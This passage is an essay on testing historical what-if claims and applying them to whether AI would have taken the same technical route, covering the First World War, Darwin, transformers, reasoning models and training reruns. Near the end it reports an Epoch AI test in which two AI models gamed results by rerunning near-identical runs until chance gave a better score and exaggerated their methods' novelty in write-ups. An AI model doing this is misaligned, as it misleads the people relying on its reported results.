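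Clancy then argues that the number of possible combinations may matter less than the number of useful ones. Suppose two civilisations each discover 1,000 useful technologies at random. If a million useful ones exist, the two lists will share about one. If only 2,000 exist, they will share about 500. Clancy suggests that useful designs may be rare, as they may be in biology, and that inventors can reach the same laws of nature by many routes. Unlike evolution, people can also skip combinations that will obviously fail, which should increase the overlap.

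Nobody knows how many useful technologies there are, so this remains an argument about what is plausible. Clancy thinks path dependence is strong but limited. He expects major technologies to appear eventually in almost any rerun of history, but thinks governments can still greatly influence when they appear, in what order and in what form.

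## How to test a what-if claim about history

Clancy's view that major technologies would appear in almost any rerun of history is a what-if claim, and so is any statement that an event mattered. Saying that a law, an inventor or a murder changed history implies that events would probably have gone differently without it. Moynihan (2026) writes in *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought* that actions matter only if their consequences would not otherwise have happened. Even historians who dislike what-ifs depend on them. E. H. Carr dismissed them as "parlour games", but Lebow (2000) points out in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* that Carr's own history of the Soviet Union implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

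Nobody can rerun a war or a decision at an AI company, but there is good data for testing a few what-if claims. To work out how many British men of each age died because of the First World War, the historian Jay Winter used pre-war life insurance records to project what death rates would have been without the war, and compared those projections with the actual rates. This works because the records cover many people over many years. Most what-if claims concern a single event without such records, so historians have to argue from theory and similar cases.

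### Six criteria

Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria for judging what-if claims. The first is clarity about what changes and what is supposed to follow. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, gives an example in which the outcome depends on why the change happened. If there is no oatmeal in his kitchen because his children have eaten it, he has bread for breakfast instead. If there is none because nobody has been to the shop, there is probably no bread either.

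Cotenability, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, means that the assumptions behind a what-if must be compatible with the change and with one another. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued in 1964 that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because engineers would have developed the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that people who could build cars could also have built railways. Lebow gives the example of the claim that Richard Nixon would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 if he had won the 1960 election. But Nixon would probably also have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If that had overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

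Tetlock and Belkin's third criterion, the minimal-rewrite rule, is that a what-if should change as few well-established facts as possible. For example, it may suppose that Napoleon won a battle he narrowly lost, but not that he had missiles.

The remaining criteria are that the reasoning linking the change to its result should fit established theory and known statistics, and should have further implications that someone can check. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, cites a study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken that compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with those that failed. Whether a bullet hits is largely luck, so the comparison resembles an experiment. Successful attempts, unlike failed ones, affected the likelihood of war and of changes in political institutions. This is evidence that a leader's survival can matter, but not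 that it mattered in any particular case.

The demand for further implications is meant to exclude generalisations that are true only by accident. For example, Virmajoki owns only Adidas shirts, but we cannot infer from this what brand he would own if a friend had bought him a shirt from a Nike shop.

These three criteria are hard to meet in the study of war and diplomacy, where scholars agree on few laws. Tetlock and Belkin worried that each school of thought would produce what-ifs to suit its own theory. Virmajoki is less troubled by this and suggests mapping the different pasts that each theory allows. Levy treats statistics and further implications as part of the fit with theory. He says analysts should also compare rival what-ifs and ask whether later events would have brought history back to its original course. Lebow thinks such rules can weed out bad what-ifs but cannot prove good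 ones.

### Weber's rule and Lewis's small miracles

The minimal-rewrite rule, named by Tetlock and Belkin, goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber's 1905 essay *Critical Studies in the Logic of the Cultural Sciences*. Weber wanted historians to imagine an event removed or altered and ask what would probably have followed. If the Persians had won the Battle of Marathon in 490 BC, they would probably have imposed a religious regime on Greece, and Europe would have lost much of classical Greek thought, so the battle counts as a cause of that later culture. Weber contrasted it with two shots outside the royal palace in Berlin that supposedly set off the revolution of March 1848. Discontent was so widespread that some other incident would probably have done the same. According to Lebow, Weber wanted few changes because people's behaviour becomes less predictable the more we alter their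 values, goals and circumstances.

The American philosopher David Lewis reached similar advice by asking what makes a what-if claim true, rather than how a historian can judge one, as Weber had. His answer uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have been. "If A had happened, B would have happened" is true if, among the worlds where A happens, B happens in those most like ours. If our world is deterministic, a different event today would normally require a different past all the way back. Lewis avoided this by allowing a small miracle, a local breach of natural law shortly before A, such as a few extra neurons firing in someone's brain. From then on, everything follows the usual laws.

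In the postscripts to his paper *Causation*, Lewis argued that imagining the world without an entire economic depression takes us so far from actual events that we "lose control over our counterfactuals". For instance, some of the firms that went bankrupt had started up because of the depression, and it is unclear whether the imagined world should include them. He suggested asking about one part of the depression and one bankruptcy at a time. To allow for chance, he counted an event as a cause if the effect would have been much less probable without it, where "much less" means by a large factor.

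Historians seldom need to imagine a miracle to test a what-if claim, because near misses are common. Using a near miss also avoids Beatty's objection to altered starting points, since it requires no outside intervention.

### If Franz Ferdinand had survived

On 28 June 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, visited Sarajevo, where several young men were waiting to kill him. One threw a bomb that missed. Later the archduke's car took a wrong turn and stopped in front of another of the men, Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke and his wife, Sophie, at close range. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and attacked it a month later. Russia backed Serbia, Germany backed Austria-Hungary, and within days most of Europe's great powers were at war.

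Suppose the driver does not take the wrong turn and the archduke leaves Sarajevo alive. This is a very small change, and Levy thinks a failed attempt was more likely than a successful one. But the claim still needs to specify how the archduke survives. If Princip had killed only Sophie, Austria-Hungary would have had a stronger reason to attack Serbia than if the earlier bomb had been the only attack.

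Everything else up to that moment stays the same, including the bomb, the alliances and Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia. Germany still fears Russia's growing army and still has the Schlieffen Plan, which called for defeating France before Russia could mobilise, so a war in the east would spread to the west. The archduke, who had opposed war with Serbia, is still alive to oppose it again.

Lebow argues that peace would probably have lasted. He thinks that by 1917 Russia would have been so strong that Germany would have had to replace the Schlieffen Plan with a defensive strategy, which would have made its leaders more cautious in a crisis. Levy replies that German leaders would have seen this coming and would have been even more eager to fight before Russia became too strong. The table breaks Lebow's scenario into steps. The probabilities are rough guesses, and each assumes that the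 steps above it have happened.

| Step | Rough probability |
|---|---|
| The bomb does not lead to a great-power war in the summer of 1914 | 95% |
| No later crisis in the Balkans leads to one by the end of 1917 | 70% |
| Germany does not start one by then to forestall Russia | 70% |
| Germany gives up the Schlieffen Plan and becomes more cautious | 60% |

Each of the four steps is more likely than not, but the probability that all four happen is only about 28 percent. The first three are enough for peace until the end of 1917, and the probability that all three happen is about 47 percent. In the other 53 percent of cases, the great powers go to war by a different route. Of those 53 percentage points, about 5 come from the bomb, about 28 from a later Balkan crisis, and about 20 from a German decision to strike first.

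Levy calls such routes back to the original outcome "redirecting counterfactuals". He quotes McGeorge Bundy, the US national security adviser, on the 1965 attack on a US base at Pleiku, which many see as a cause of America's escalation in Vietnam. Bundy said that Pleikus were like streetcars, because anyone who missed one could soon catch another.

To judge how much the murder mattered, we also need the probability of war after it. Suppose that on the evening of 28 June there was a 50 percent chance of a great-power war that summer, and that if diplomats had settled the crisis, the later risks would have been the same as in the table above.

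| Outcome | Archduke survives | Archduke is dead |
|---|---|---|
| A war set off by his murder | 0% | 50% |
| A great-power war in the summer of 1914 | 5% | 50% |
| A great-power war by the end of 1917 | 53% | 76% |

The answer therefore depends on how precisely the outcome is described. The murder was necessary for "this war", and it made a war that summer ten times as likely, so it is clearly a cause on Lewis's account. But it raised the chance of a great-power war by the end of 1917 by less than half, which is hardly a large factor.

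Lebow and Levy disagree mainly about the second and third steps. If both steps had a 90 percent chance of going peacefully, the archduke's death would raise the chance of war by 1917 from 23 to 60 percent. If Germany had a 20 percent chance of holding back, his death would raise it only from 87 to 93 percent. Better evidence on German intentions would therefore help settle the dispute more than further detail about Sarajevo. Levy would begin by asking whether the conditions that led Germany to choose war in 1914 would have lasted another two or three years.

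The historian Paul Schroeder asked what it would have taken to avoid the First World War, and concluded that the necessary changes were too many and too difficult. This is compatible with the fact that the assassination in Sarajevo nearly failed, because one trigger for a war can be easy to remove even when the conditions that make war likely are hard to change.

### Problems with the minimal-rewrite rule

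Historians who follow the rule will mostly choose assassinations, illnesses, storms and close elections, because it is easy to imagine these turning out differently. Deep causes rarely qualify. Levy's example is the claim that the Cold War would not have happened if the Soviet Union had been a democracy. Anything that could have made it a democracy by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the peace to democracy. If researchers test only accidents, accidents will seem to explain more of history than they do. Schroeder complained that a major change alters too much to explain what really happened, while a minor change alters too little.

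Virmajoki defends the rule for limited purposes. Small changes are easier to compare with known cases, and they are the right choice for showing that an outcome was contingent. But if a different X would have led to a different Y, then X helps to explain Y, however far-fetched the change.

It can also be unclear which change is smallest. Blaise Pascal suggested that Roman history would have been different if Cleopatra had been less attractive to Mark Antony. This changes only one face, but Lebow objects that nothing in the circumstances suggests how it could have happened. He prefers to remove Ronald Reagan from the end of the Cold War by moving the bullet that hit Reagan in 1981 a few millimetres, which is simpler than making him lose the 1980 election.

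Some changes that look small require much larger ones. European towns could have saved many lives in the Black Death by restricting travel and trade. But people in the fourteenth century would first have had to believe that human action could stop the disease, and town governments would have had to overrule their merchants. Levy proposes judging a change by its probability instead of its size. The more likely the alternative was beforehand, and the less likely the actual event, the better the what-if.

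A what-if claim becomes less probable with each uncertain step it adds, even when the initial change is small. Lebow imagines Mozart living to 65 and developing a new style that holds Romanticism in check, which weakens nationalism and eventually prevents the First World War and the Holocaust. If each step has even odds, a chain of five steps has a probability of about 3 percent, and a chain of eight has less than half a percent. Levy advises historians to keep what-ifs short because saying what would have followed a change is as hard as forecasting the future. The low probabilities apply to one detailed alternative among many, so they do not show that the actual course of events was inevitable. If Mozart had lived to 65, the twentieth century might well have been very different, but in some other way than Lebow describes.

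### Richard Evans's criticism

The historian Richard Evans made a broader attack in his 2013 book *Altered Pasts*, writing that "wishful thinking is everywhere in the world of historical counterfactual". The criticism fits Niall Ferguson's suggestion that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, even for a few weeks, continental Europe might have become something like today's European Union. Lebow, who supports the use of what-ifs, calls this outlandish. Germany would have had to defeat France and Russia, the other nations would have had to accept German dominance, and Germany itself would have had to become peaceful and liberal. Ferguson gave no argument for these steps.

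Levy accepts that people often choose what-ifs to suit their politics, but argues that historians cannot explain events without them. A historian who says that the archduke's murder caused the war is already making a claim about what would have happened without it, and leaving that claim unstated makes it harder to check. The danger of wishful thinking is a reason to state each step and test it against a rival account.

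Levy also objects to Evans's definition of a counterfactual as a change that leads to a different outcome, because careful studies often conclude that little would have changed. For example, Frank Harvey examined the beliefs of Al Gore, who narrowly lost the 2000 US presidential election, and of Gore's likely advisers, along with public opinion and the failures of American intelligence. He concluded that a President Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too. Other scholars dispute this, but it is not obviously wishful thinking. Evans's criticism is more damaging to long stories about alternative worlds than to short claims about one decision. Levy finds it ironic that some writers use a what-if to show that history is open and then treat everything after the change as inevitable.

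### How experts judge what-ifs

Rough probabilities like those for 1914 come from human judgement, which has its own biases. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how something turned out have trouble recalling how uncertain it once seemed. According to Gilman in *Thinking Historically about the Future*, historians are prone to this too because they work backwards from a known result.

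Philip Tetlock and Lebow looked for a remedy in experiments on foreign-policy experts, published in 2001. In one experiment, they asked one group how inevitable the peaceful end of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis had been. They gave a second group the same questions and described three moments when the crisis might have taken a different turn. A third group received all of this, plus arguments for why each turn was plausible. The more detail the experts received about the alternatives, the more contingent they thought the outcome had been.

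In another experiment, experts judged when a peaceful end to the crisis had become inevitable and when all the more violent endings had become impossible. These are the same moment, since the crisis had to end one way or the other, yet the experts gave systematically different answers. They saw more contingency when asked about the violent endings.

Lebow regards detailed what-ifs as a useful correction to hindsight. But the experiments cannot show which answers were closer to the truth, because nobody knows how likely a war was in 1962. A vivid description can make an event seem more likely without adding any evidence. Lebow cites an earlier study in which people who read possible life stories of patients after therapy rated those events as more likely, even though the researchers had told them the stories were invented. Asking experts for the chances of both peaceful and violent endings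 can at least reveal inconsistent estimates. An expert who gives a peaceful ending a 70 percent chance and violent endings a 45 percent chance has made a mistake, because the two must add up to 100.

In a survey of specialists in international relations, those most inclined to accept general theories were also the most dismissive of plausible what-ifs and the most likely to argue that later events would have put history back on course. Levy's argument about 1914 takes that form. This does not make it wrong, but it is a reason to examine the third step closely.

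### Biology without Darwin, genetics without Mendel

Some historians of science have tried to find evidence for their what-if claims. In *Darwin Deleted* (2013), Peter Bowler imagines that a storm washes Charles Darwin overboard during his voyage on the *Beagle*. Bowler thinks most biologists would still have accepted evolution by the late nineteenth century, but that natural selection would not have become prominent until the twentieth. Alfred Russel Wallace would still have thought of natural selection, but Bowler doubts that he had the standing or the evidence to persuade others as Darwin did.

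The change is as small as the one in Sarajevo, and Bowler supports the next steps with what biologists actually believed. Around 1900, many accepted evolution but thought natural selection played only a minor part. They preferred other explanations, such as the inheritance of characteristics that parents had acquired during their lives, so those explanations were available and respectable. The difficulty is cotenability, because Darwin's book had helped persuade many of these biologists that evolution happened. Their views show which alternatives to natural selection appealed to people in a world with Darwin, which is only indirect evidence about a world without him.

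Gregory Radick, a historian of science at the University of Leeds, went further and tested part of a what-if claim on students. He asks what genetics would have become if the Oxford biologist W. F. R. Weldon had lived to publish his book on inheritance, which was unfinished when he died in 1906. Most genetics courses begin with Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, in which a single inherited factor makes a seed yellow or green. Weldon objected that real peas vary continuously in colour, and that a factor's effect depends on its surroundings and on the rest of the plant's ancestry.

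Radick and his colleague Annie Jamieson taught an introductory genetics course based on Weldon's emphasis, putting development and environment first and Mendel's peas later. Before and after the course, they measured how strongly their students, and students on a standard course, believed that genes determine what people are like. On average, the belief weakened among students on the Weldon course and did not change among those on the standard course.

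In Tetlock and Belkin's terms, the study tested a further implication of the what-if, that the examples people first learn genetics from affect how much they think genes control. The study was small and exploratory, and Jamieson and Radick did not assign students to the courses at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. It also could not test whether Weldon's book would have persuaded the biologists of 1906. Many of them were already using Mendel's rules to predict the results of breeding experiments, and Weldon would have had to offer them something as useful.

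## Would AI have taken the same technical route?

The more specifically we describe today's AI, the weaker the case that a rerun of history would inevitably have produced it. Broadly, AI now means machines that use large amounts of computation to learn from large amounts of data, instead of following rules that experts write. More specifically, these machines are deep neural networks running on graphics chips, and most are transformers, a design from 2017 in which each word of a passage can draw directly on the others. The most specific description includes the particular series of training steps that companies use to turn these networks into chat assistants.

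### Learning from data

Early AI researchers mostly tried to write down what people know. In the 1970s a group at IBM instead approached speech recognition by using patterns in large samples of text to predict the most likely sequence of words. *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, by Xiaochang Li in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes much of the group's success to advantages that only IBM had. The company had more computing power than anyone else and about 100 million words of digitised text. It had the text because its keypunch operators had copied more than 100,000 pages of testimony onto punched cards during an antitrust case that ran from 1969 to 1982. Li concludes that the rise of data-driven AI was "neither natural nor inevitable".

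The lawsuit probably affected when AI took this route more than whether it did. Digitised text was scarce in the 1970s, but the web later made it widely available. The Pile, a public collection of English documents for training language models, holds about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 3,000 times as much as IBM had. Without the antitrust case, researchers would still eventually have had plentiful text and cheap computing, and methods that improve with both would have been hard to overlook.

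Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, place a different turning point in the late 1980s. After AI had failed to live up to its early promises and funding had shrunk, the US government pushed the field towards benchmarks, standard sets of examples used to score any method's accuracy. These benchmarks give no credit for explaining a result or using little electricity. If funders had asked for systems that people could understand, other approaches might have lasted longer. But Koch and Peterson also argue that deep learning took over because it gained the most from growing data and computing power, not because of any major intellectual advance. If so, its rise depended less on any one person's idea.

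Computing power was growing for reasons that had little to do with AI. In 1998 the computer scientist Yann LeCun described a network for reading documents that had 60,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, had a similar design and 60 million parameters. Between the two networks, the number of parameters doubled about every 17 months, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years.

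Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that the course of technology is largely fixed. This claim is disputed. They cite GPT-4 as evidence that inventions appear soon after they become possible. From the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, they infer that enough computing power for such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But Nvidia's revenue had grown partly because companies were already buying its chips for deep learning, so the computing power was a product of the route AI had taken. The short gap shows that companies moved quickly along a route they had already chosen, but it is much weaker evidence that they would choose the same route in a rerun.

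### The surprise of 2012

AlexNet, whose victory started the deep learning boom, combined three projects that had each met with widespread doubt, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had worked on neural networks for decades, although by 2008 many researchers had moved on to other methods. In 2006 Nvidia had released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games, for other calculations. By the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 percent. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, was compiling ImageNet, a set of 14 million labelled images, and a mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far". She had calculated that labelling the images with student help would take more than 18 years, but Amazon's new marketplace for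 small online tasks cut that to two.

Li also set up a contest using part of ImageNet. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used an older method and made only small improvements. In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever trained AlexNet on two gaming GPUs and reached 85 percent accuracy, ten percentage points above the previous winner.

If any of the three projects had stopped, AlexNet would not have won that contest. But experts' surprise at the result doesn't mean it was unlikely. Hinton's group had already trained a speech-recognition network with CUDA in 2009. In 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland won a traffic-sign recognition contest with the same general type of network as AlexNet, also running on GPUs. Gamers would have paid for better graphics chips whether or not AI researchers wanted them. Without ImageNet, the turning point would probably have come through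 speech or another set of images, perhaps a few years later. Similarly, later Balkan crises might have led to war if Franz Ferdinand had survived.

### The hardware lottery

It is less clear that a rerun would have led to transformers. In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins partly because it suits the available hardware and software. One of her main examples was neural networks, which made little progress for decades on chips that ran them slowly.

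Transformers suit GPUs well because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which GPUs can do in parallel. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes the resulting feedback, in which a design that is cheap to train attracts more experiments, better software and more investment, which can eventually make its popularity look like proof that it was bound to win. Arthur's model of increasing returns has the same pattern, with buyers instead of researchers.

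The feedback has continued since Hooker wrote. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that GPUs still dominate in many settings, partly because their software is mature. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed mainly for transformers could sideline other designs, such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing one token at a time. It quotes Hooker's argument that specialised hardware makes it "increasingly costly to stray off of the beaten path".

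Hooker's hardware lottery describes the field well, but it is hard to use as evidence that transformers won by accident. *The Giant Hippocampus* accepts that the lottery does not show that any alternative was better. The rivals of transformers, like those of light-water reactors, have had far less development, so nobody can compare them fairly.

The choice of hardware was also less arbitrary than its link with video games suggests. From the mid-2000s chipmakers could no longer make each calculation much faster, so they used extra transistors to do more calculations at once. The same physical limits would apply in any rerun and would favour methods that can be split into parallel pieces. The AI chips that Google designed also specialise in multiplying tables of numbers. A rerun would therefore probably lead to large networks on parallel chips, but the leading chipmaker and the network design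 could easily be different.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

The choice of design would matter less if different networks learned much the same things. For each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, a network computes long lists of numbers, called its representation of that input. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They reported convergence even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text.

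*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two flaws in the usual measurements of similarity between networks. Scores for overall similarity rise when networks represent each input with more numbers, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which inflates the scores of networks with many layers. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the images and captions so that they no longer matched, and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced.

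Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with text. One standard measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For a measure that looks only at each item's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Two unrelated networks would share about 1 percent of these neighbours by chance. The researchers concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

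*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the agreement is not only local. For each network, the researchers found the shortest set of links that joins all the items, and they counted the links that two networks shared. More capable networks generally shared more links, but this trend flattened as the researchers required the lengths of the links to match more closely.

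The agreement between vision models and language models resembles convergent evolution, and it raises the same question of whether the cases are independent. Images and text are different kinds of data, so this agreement is better evidence of convergence than agreement between two chatbots trained on the same web pages. But some of the vision models had learned from captioned images, and the networks were mostly transformers. The agreement therefore suggests that what such networks learn does not depend much on who trains them, though it cannot show that researchers would have chosen such networks if history were replayed.

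Models with similar representations can still give different answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of their representations averaged 0.875 in the earlier layers, which mainly process the question, and 0.274 in the later layers, which produce the answer. The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), but in mathematics the reverse was true.

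Untrained networks with random parameters scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. Usama and Chang take this as a sign that much of the similarity comes from shared design. Gröger and colleagues found that Usama and Chang's main measure is inflated when the lists of numbers are long compared with the number of test items, as they were here, so the high scores may mean little. The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is harder to explain by inflation, because the models and problems were the same.

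### Reasoning models and copying

The reasoning models released in 2024 and 2025 offer a test of independent invention. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the model gets rewards for good answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Alibaba, Google and Moonshot AI also released reasoning models between November 2024 and January 2025.

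The later laboratories already knew that the approach worked, so these releases were not fully independent discoveries. OpenAI kept the details of its method secret but announced that results kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap by outside researchers for reproducing o1, begins from that announcement.

To see how much such news can matter, suppose ten laboratories could build a reasoning model. Each has a 1 percent chance of doing so in any month before anyone has shown that it works, and a 10 percent chance afterwards. The chance that at least one succeeds within four months is about 33 percent without the news and over 98 percent with it. The four-month gap between o1 and R1 therefore understates how long another laboratory would have taken to build such a model if OpenAI had never built o1. Even without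 the news, though, the first success would come after about ten and a half months on average.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, also accused DeepSeek of direct copying. He said there was "substantial evidence" that it had used distillation, which means training one model on another's output, but Fortune (2025) reported that he gave no details. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told the scientists who reviewed its work that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It accepted that the underlying model had learned from the web, which contains text by other AI systems. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall, could not be completely sure, but thought that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without copied examples.

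DeepSeek had also been working on related methods before o1. Its February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning described the reinforcement-learning technique that it later used for R1, so R1 is probably a partly independent invention. Barnett and colleagues cite a clearer case of independent invention, the process for smelting aluminium, which Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each invented in 1886 without knowing of the other. The table shows how the value of a match depends on what the second inventor had.

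| What the second inventor had | Example | What the match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the first | Hall and Héroult, 1886 | The invention did not depend on either person |
| News that the approach worked | Laboratories that followed o1 | The approach was within reach once people knew to try it |
| The published method | Laboratories that used R1's method in 2025 | The method is repeatable |
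| The first model's output | What Sacks accused DeepSeek of | Almost nothing about invention |

Much of the later agreement belongs in the third row. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

### Training a chat assistant

R1 also helps to separate a model's abilities from its manner as an assistant. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, using rewards for correct answers and the right format. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that R1-Zero skipped the usual stage of learning from written examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that it reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the company added thousands of examples of conversational thinking, more training on selected answers, and a final round of reinforcement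 learning to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

Any company selling to the public would want readable answers, so a rerun would probably include some version of these steps. The definitions of helpful and harmful could more easily have been different, as could the choice to present the system as one polite character who answers questions in turn. The similarity between different companies' assistants is weak evidence that this form was inevitable, because their makers had all seen ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and most of their models were trained on web text that included its answers.

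### Fifty training runs

Researchers can rerun the training of a single model. A number called the seed determines the random starting values of the model's parameters and the shuffled order of its training text. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The design, training text and code stayed the same.

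Models of the same size reached nearly the same accuracy on multiple-choice tests, whatever their seed. They also learned in similar phases, making most of their progress between steps 10,000 and 100,000 of a 143,000-step run. But they often gave different answers to the same question, so, as in Lenski's flasks, overall performance was more repeatable than the details behind it. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of about 0.5. On a test with four options, if models choose each option equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62 percent of the questions.

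Two of the fifty runs had sudden spikes in their errors and worse final results. Both were among the ten runs of the largest size. If every run had been equally likely to fail, two failures would both fall in that group only about 4 percent of the time, which weakly suggests that larger models are less stable. Computing costs limited the study to models with at most 410 million parameters, while DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. But measures of what the models learned followed very similar courses at all five sizes, so small models may be a fair guide to larger ones.

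*PolyPythias* is a parallel replay, like Lenski's twelve populations, and it measures only the effect of chance for a fixed recipe. To find out how much the recipe matters, researchers would need to run several recipes several times each, as in Travisano's experiment with maltose. Usama and Chang compared many recipes but ran each only once.

### Asking AI to reinvent a method

Another kind of replay starts before an invention and tests whether someone else would make it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one. The models had no internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours of GPU time. The comparison was with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human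 invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

Neither model came close to SDPO. Sol's method, which seems to be copied from older ones, achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, or 15 percent after accounting for slower training. Fable's method gave no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both exaggerated in their write-ups how new their methods were.

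These two failures are weak evidence that SDPO was hard to find. Each model tried once, and if each had an even chance of success, both would fail a quarter of the time. Many human groups work on such problems, and only one of them has to find a method. Newer models that had probably read the SDPO paper also fell short of its results, although GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. The idea was therefore hard to implement, and the first two models might have failed even if they had thought of it.

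Under this scoring, a model could have succeeded with a method quite unlike SDPO, as long as it improved training by as much. The test therefore measures whether the gain would recur, not whether the same method would. Success would have shown that a system that knew the field's earlier work could achieve the gain, but not that researchers in a different history would have done that earlier work. Testing whether AI would have taken the same technical route would require models trained only on text from before 2012, given many attempts to design a learning machine and no hint that neural networks were the answer.

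## How much one decision can change the course of AI

Even if a rerun of history would probably produce large learning networks again, one company's decision might change when they arrive, who builds them first and how safe they are. Barnett and colleagues think such decisions matter little. They argue that people discover the "tech tree", the order in which inventions depend on one another, rather than design it. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers may slow the water but don't stop it from reaching the valley floor.

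The essay applies this argument to the choice between AI agents that replace workers and AI tools that help them. A worker with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues conclude that full automation will outcompete the tools, so the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

### Nuclear power and cloning

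Two technologies seem to contradict them. The United States nearly gave up nuclear power, and no country has pursued human cloning. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and dams do much the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. They concede that cloning looks like a real exception, but argue that a clone would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and only about one human generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

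These replies narrow the claim from roughly all technologies to those that quickly give their adopters an overwhelming economic or military advantage. According to the essay, governments may be able to delay or regulate even those. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that the claim cannot be refuted, because any technology people do without can be dismissed as not decisive. Someone could test the claim by listing the decisive technologies in advance and then checking whether any country gave one up, but neither side has done this.

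The essay's other examples are failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchs tried to censor the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. In each case governments were trying to contain something that already existed, so the examples are good evidence that useful techniques spread, but weaker evidence that nobody can change the order in which inventions appear. Some containment also lasted for centuries, as when China kept silk-making from spreading west, although silk never gave its makers an overwhelming advantage.

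### Can people steer technology?

Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, thinks people can choose which of several reachable technologies to develop first. Governments paid for renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. But renewables and fossil fuels can substitute for each other, so Barnett and colleagues could accept this example without giving up their claim.

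The history of AI is a better test. Drago points out that Google published the transformer design when keeping it secret might have been more profitable, that donors who expected no return funded OpenAI at the start, and that most people at OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. He concludes that these choices brought general AI decades closer, and cites how much experts have shortened their forecasts since 2020. Shorter forecasts show that the experts were surprised, but not how long AI would have taken without those choices. Other groups were close to AlexNet's result in 2012, which suggests that some of the gains would have come anyway.

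Drago also argues that people who believe an outcome is inevitable have no need to recruit staff to bring it about. This objection is weak because Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want automation sooner.

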